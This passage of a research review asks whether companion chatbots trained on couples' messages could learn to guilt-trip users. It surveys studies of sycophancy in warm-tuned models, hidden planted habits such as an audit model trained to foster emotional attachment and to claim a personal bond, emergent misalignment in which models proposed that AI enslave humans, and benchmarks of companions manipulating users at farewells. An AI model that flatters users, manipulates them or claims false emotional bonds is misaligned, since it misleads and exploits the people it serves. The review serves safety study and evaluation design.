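In one especially odd error, the warm version of Mistral Small named John Swinney when asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The right answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded. The reply also included an apology for an earlier mix-up and thanks to the user for pointing it out, although the user had mentioned no mix-up.

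The researchers then added a personal remark to each question.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| How much depended on the answer | 7.42 |
| A remark about the user's relationship with the chatbot | 6.55 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 |
| Sadness alone | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.24 |

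The result for sadness is worrying for companion apps, because people often turn to them when they are unhappy. Expressing closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference, but this was tested with a single affectionate sentence, which is weak evidence about the effect of closeness built over months of conversation.

Some questions also included a mistaken belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

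The study suggests that a model can learn a habit nobody meant to teach it, since the researchers told GPT-4o to keep the facts intact when it rewrote replies, and checked a sample of 50. A developer who removed every guilt-trip from a collection of couples' messages therefore could not assume that a model would learn only affection from the rest. The study is not evidence that warmth causes guilt-tripping, because a sycophantic companion is not necessarily clingy. If anything, a model that agrees with everything should let users go when they say they are going to bed.

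### Was warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors to 6.99 points.

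The most important check was fine-tuning three of the larger models on the same conversations in a cold style, without reassurance, encouragement or "we". The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. According to the 2025 version, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual mistakes it had introduced when making the replies warm would probably have remained in the cold models' training data.

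Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that there was also no comparison with models trained on the same kind of conversations in their original tone. They built a larger dataset of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and fine-tuned three small models on it, with and without rewriting the conversations in a warmer tone. The table shows the average fall in the models' scores on questions about misconceptions, general knowledge and medicine.

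| Model | Fall after training in the original tone, in points | Fall after training in a warm tone, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 9.0 | 5.3 |

Most of the damage occurred without added warmth. Shi and colleagues conclude that "Warmth is not the root cause" and instead blame the mismatch between long, casual conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

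That claim is too strong. If the conversations alone were responsible, the cold models should also have become less accurate, and they mostly did not. Both results may be right for the models tested. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, which fine-tuning may damage more easily. Two of their three tests in the table were multiple-choice, so the model did not have to write the kind of reply in which kindness and accuracy can conflict. Their sycophancy test could hardly have detected an increase, because the original models already sided with the user about 95% of the time.

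A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth is partly to blame. They fine-tuned the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One version of the examples was warm throughout, while the other used a tone suited to the subject, such as firm for mistaken opinions and warm for distress. Most scores changed much less than before. But on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, the models trained on the warm version lost 23, 9 and 13 points, while those trained on varied tones lost 8, gained 20 and lost 6. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

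Shi and colleagues also put sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after factual questions. This improved scores on the same honesty test in all six model versions they tried, but worsened medical reasoning in five. The original Llama model's medical score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering.

The dispute matters for any study of behavioural contamination. If a model became needier after training on couples' messages, the cause might be the intimate content, or it might be that fine-tuning on any human conversation weakens the politeness its developer had trained into it.

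### A trained claim of a personal bond

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour closer to that of a companion. To detect habits that a model has but rarely displays, they fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of a suspected habit while changing only a small, random share of its adjustable weights. A model that already has the habit should learn it more easily under this restriction than one that does not.

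They measure this with the ratio

*R* = *e*(*p*) / *e*(1),

where *e*(*p*) is how strongly the model displays the habit after training changes a share *p* of the adjustable weights, and *e*(1) is the same score after training that can change all of them. For example, one Qwen model was known to claim falsely that it had run computer code. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for that habit, but 0 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in the model.

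The attachment test used a model from AuditBench, a set of models that other researchers had deliberately given hidden habits. This one was a version of Qwen3-14B trained to encourage users to become emotionally attached to it. In one prompt used to check for the habit, a user thanks the chatbot for three months of help with a vegetable garden and asks whether they have "built something special". The model encouraged attachment in more than half of its answers to such prompts, far more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B.

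Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on 200 examples of a related behaviour, in which a user asked for advice about a human relationship and the chatbot claimed to have its own bond with the user. In one example, the chatbot said "I feel a lasting personal bond with you" and claimed that the user's happiness affected its emotions. The attachment model learned to make such claims more readily than the ordinary model, and the difference was clearest when training could change 10% to 20% of the adjustable weights.

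The model also made these claims in response to prompts that were not in the training data, but those prompts were not very different from the training examples. In one training example, the user's partner has become less talkative while finishing an important project. A test prompt describes the same partner and project, and differs mainly in how the user asks for advice. The researchers did not report whether the model claimed a bond when someone asked about tax, or how it responded when someone said goodbye.

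Kane and colleagues deliberately chose a behaviour that the attachment model rarely showed before this extra training. The model had learned to encourage attachment in some conversations, but it seldom declared a bond when giving relationship advice. It simply learned to do so more easily. If contamination from couples' messages works the same way, a companion might pass a test of how it says goodbye and then become clingy after a later update that rewards longer conversations.

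An auditor with access to a companion's weights could use the method to look for this by fine-tuning the companion and the model it was built from on the same 200 pleading goodbyes, then comparing how easily each learned to plead. A difference would not show whether the companion had acquired the tendency from people's messages or from engagement optimisation. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method raises false alarms or misses an existing habit.

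Some models that weren't designed as companions can still sound distressed. Google's general-purpose model Gemma 3 27B, for example, can express apparent despair after several turns of conversation. When Kane and colleagues trained it on distressed replies to difficult puzzles, changing 15% to 25% of the adjustable weights produced about as much distress as changing all of them. Two comparison models required changes to a larger share. A companion built on Gemma might therefore sound hurt when a user leaves, even if its developer trained it only on cheerful conversations, but nobody has tested this.

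### When narrow training changes other behaviour

Ibrahim and colleagues connect their results to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) gives their best-known example. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the chatbot supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans.

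The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model now had an innocent reason for writing it. A plausible explanation is that the original examples had taught the model to act like someone who would secretly sabotage a user's work. An OpenAI study, *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), supports this explanation. It found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to a toxic character and help produce the bad behaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

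Something similar could happen with intimate dialogue. A person who says "Fine, go. Everyone does" at the end of a call may also resent their partner's friends and sulk after an argument. A model trained on many replies by such people might learn these other traits too, and a developer who tested only its goodbyes would miss its jealous replies when a user mentioned a new friend. The remedy might also carry over, and training on a few hundred kind goodbyes could undo much of the damage.

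But there are good reasons to expect a weaker effect. Every reply in the code experiment was harmful, whereas most messages between partners are about everyday matters such as dinner. The messages around a plea also often explain it. When Ines asks Daniel not to give up on her, she has just told him that her father is drinking again. That context may limit what a model generalises from her plea, as the security class did for the insecure code. If so, training on isolated sentences, such as those in Iruda's database, could be riskier than training on whole conversations. Training on affection also seems unlikely to make a model hostile to humanity, and the warm models continued to refuse harmful requests.

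The most relevant evidence comes from *Privacy Collapse*, in which models became worse at judging what to share after training on emotional conversations. Training a companion on ordinary emotional dialogue can therefore have unexpected side effects. The experiment did not measure clinginess, which does not necessarily accompany oversharing.

### Tests of companion behaviour

Several existing tests could help to measure contamination. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) based theirs, *INTIMA*, on 53 detailed Reddit posts about people's relationships with chatbots. They identified 31 kinds of behaviour, such as naming the chatbot, preferring it to people or using it as a therapist, and had three language models write a total of 368 prompts to illustrate them.

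Another language model rates each reply as low, medium or high on eight traits. Four encourage companionship: excessive agreement, humanlike claims, attempts to keep the user engaged, and isolation, which means presenting the chatbot as better than human company. The other four, such as suggesting that the user talk to a friend or a professional, maintain boundaries. All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Gemma 3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Isolation was the rarest of the traits that encourage companionship. These are 2025 models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

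INTIMA would be useful for detecting general changes after fine-tuning, but it has no category for a user who wants to leave. Its measure of engagement also includes ordinary follow-up questions. Some of these are annoying, as Chen and Hiniker found when they interviewed people whose companions ended every turn with a question. One companion told a student leaving for school, "Now go enjoy your day, okay?" and said it wanted to hear about his day that night. A test of clinginess has to distinguish this reply, which encourages him to return but lets him leave, from one that makes him feel guilty.

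Kaffee and colleagues found that longer replies were more likely to show any of the traits, so a model could seem needier after fine-tuning just because its replies had become longer. They used a single judge, while *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used INTIMA with three and took the most common rating. All three disagreed with one another in only about 1.6% of cases, though judges that agree can share a bias.

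Automatic scores of tone are less reliable. Shi and colleagues had people rate the empathy of individual replies, then used the ratings to rank pairs of replies to the same question. The warmth score used in the Ibrahim study matched these rankings only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while GPT-4o matched them 78% of the time. This does not invalidate the Ibrahim study, because empathy and warmth are different and people also confirmed that its models sounded warmer. But it suggests that a test for guilt-tripping should measure guilt-tripping directly.

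*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests longer conversations. It uses 1,300 combinations of a simulated user, a companion character and a situation, covering 13 kinds of harm, including manipulation and control. The simulated user tries to provoke a particular harmful behaviour, and the companion is told nothing about the test. Across ten models, the share of conversations with a harmful reply rose from 9.8% when the companion replied once to 28.1% when it replied seven times. The first reply was harmful in only about 16% of the harmful seven-reply conversations.

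This is a strong argument for testing more than one reply, but it does not show that companions become more harmful as a relationship develops. More replies give a model more chances to fail. If each reply had carried the same independent risk as the first, about 44% of the longer conversations would have failed, more than actually did. The simulated users were also trying to cause trouble, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

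The study also shows that a model can be safe in general and still be a poor companion. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest overall rate, 3.8%, but failed 27% of the tests involving infidelity. Standard safety filters helped little, and two of the three Liao and colleagues tried caught no manipulation or control. The filter they trained themselves scored 78 out of 100 for detecting control but only 46 for manipulation.

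*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), an audit by De Freitas and his colleagues, is still the best starting point for studying how companions respond to goodbyes. It provides a set of farewell messages and six named tactics, and its two raters agreed almost perfectly. However, the researchers analysed only the replies on which both raters agreed. This makes little difference when disagreement is rare, but it could remove the ambiguous replies that matter most in a subtler comparison.

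### The missing experiment

The four-model comparison described earlier would separate the effects of imitation from those of engagement optimisation. Before running it, a researcher would need to test whether training on intimate messages can cause guilt-tripping at all. That test would compare four versions of one model, and the dispute over warmth shows which controls it needs.

| Version | What it learns to write |
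|---|---|
| Original | Nothing new |
| Friends | Replies from chats between friends |
| Couples, without guilt-trips | Replies from couples' chats, except the guilt-trips |
| Couples, with guilt-trips | Replies from the same couples' chats, including the guilt-trips |

Both people in every chat would have to agree to this use. The researchers would match the three training sets for the number and length of replies and for how often someone says goodbye. In the version without guilt-trips, the model would still process the guilt-trips as context but would not be trained to write them. To keep the amount of training equal, the version with guilt-trips would skip training on the same number of harmless replies to goodbyes. All three would use the same training settings, and the researchers would repeat each training run five times with different random choices, as Kane and colleagues did, to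 avoid mistaking an unusual run for an effect of the data.

The researchers would then give every version the same mild character description and have simulated users say goodbye. Some users would leave after a few messages and others after confiding something painful. They might be going to bed, meeting a friend or deleting the app. Stock phrases could make the test too artificial. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), a test based on adult attachment theory, deals with a similar problem by having a model reword each opening line in a character's voice without changing the situation. The researchers could do the same with farewells. Each conversation should also continue for several turns after the first goodbye, because a companion might accept that one and resist the second.

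Raters would read the replies in random order without knowing which version produced them. They would mark any of the six tactics and rate each reply's warmth separately, so that "I'll miss you, sleep well" did not count as pressure. The raters should come from more than one culture, and the researchers should report disagreements between raters instead of dropping the replies they disagreed on. A language model could rate a larger set once its ratings matched the human raters' ratings.

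The work would be manageable. If one version pressured users at 2% of goodbyes and another at 5%, about 600 replies from each would give the researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting 600 replies from the original model and from each of the 15 fine-tuned models would give 9,600, which one rater could assess in about 27 hours at ten seconds each.

If the model trained on couples' chats with guilt-trips pressured users more than the one trained on the same chats without them, that would be good evidence of behavioural contamination. If both couples' models were equally clingy and the friends' model was not, something else about intimate conversation would be responsible, and filtering out guilt-trips would not help much. If all three fine-tuned models were worse than the original, the most likely cause would be the loss of the original's training to behave well.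 Testing the models on INTIMA and on some questions that contain mistaken beliefs would show whether they had changed in other ways.

Finding no difference would also be informative, but the result would apply only to the proportion of guilt-trips in the data tested. The researchers could repeat the experiment with a higher proportion, to imitate data collected from couples in trouble, and see whether the pressure on users increased as well.

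A rougher version of the experiment could use film dialogues instead of private messages. Wang and colleagues have already labelled 4,000 of them as manipulative or harmless. A researcher could fine-tune one model on each kind, then test whether either pressures users to stay when they say goodbye. Film characters are more manipulative than most partners, so a positive result would not prove that real messages have the same effect. But if even the model trained on manipulative dialogues did not pressure users, it would be harder to believe that couples' much milder messages had caused companion apps to do so.
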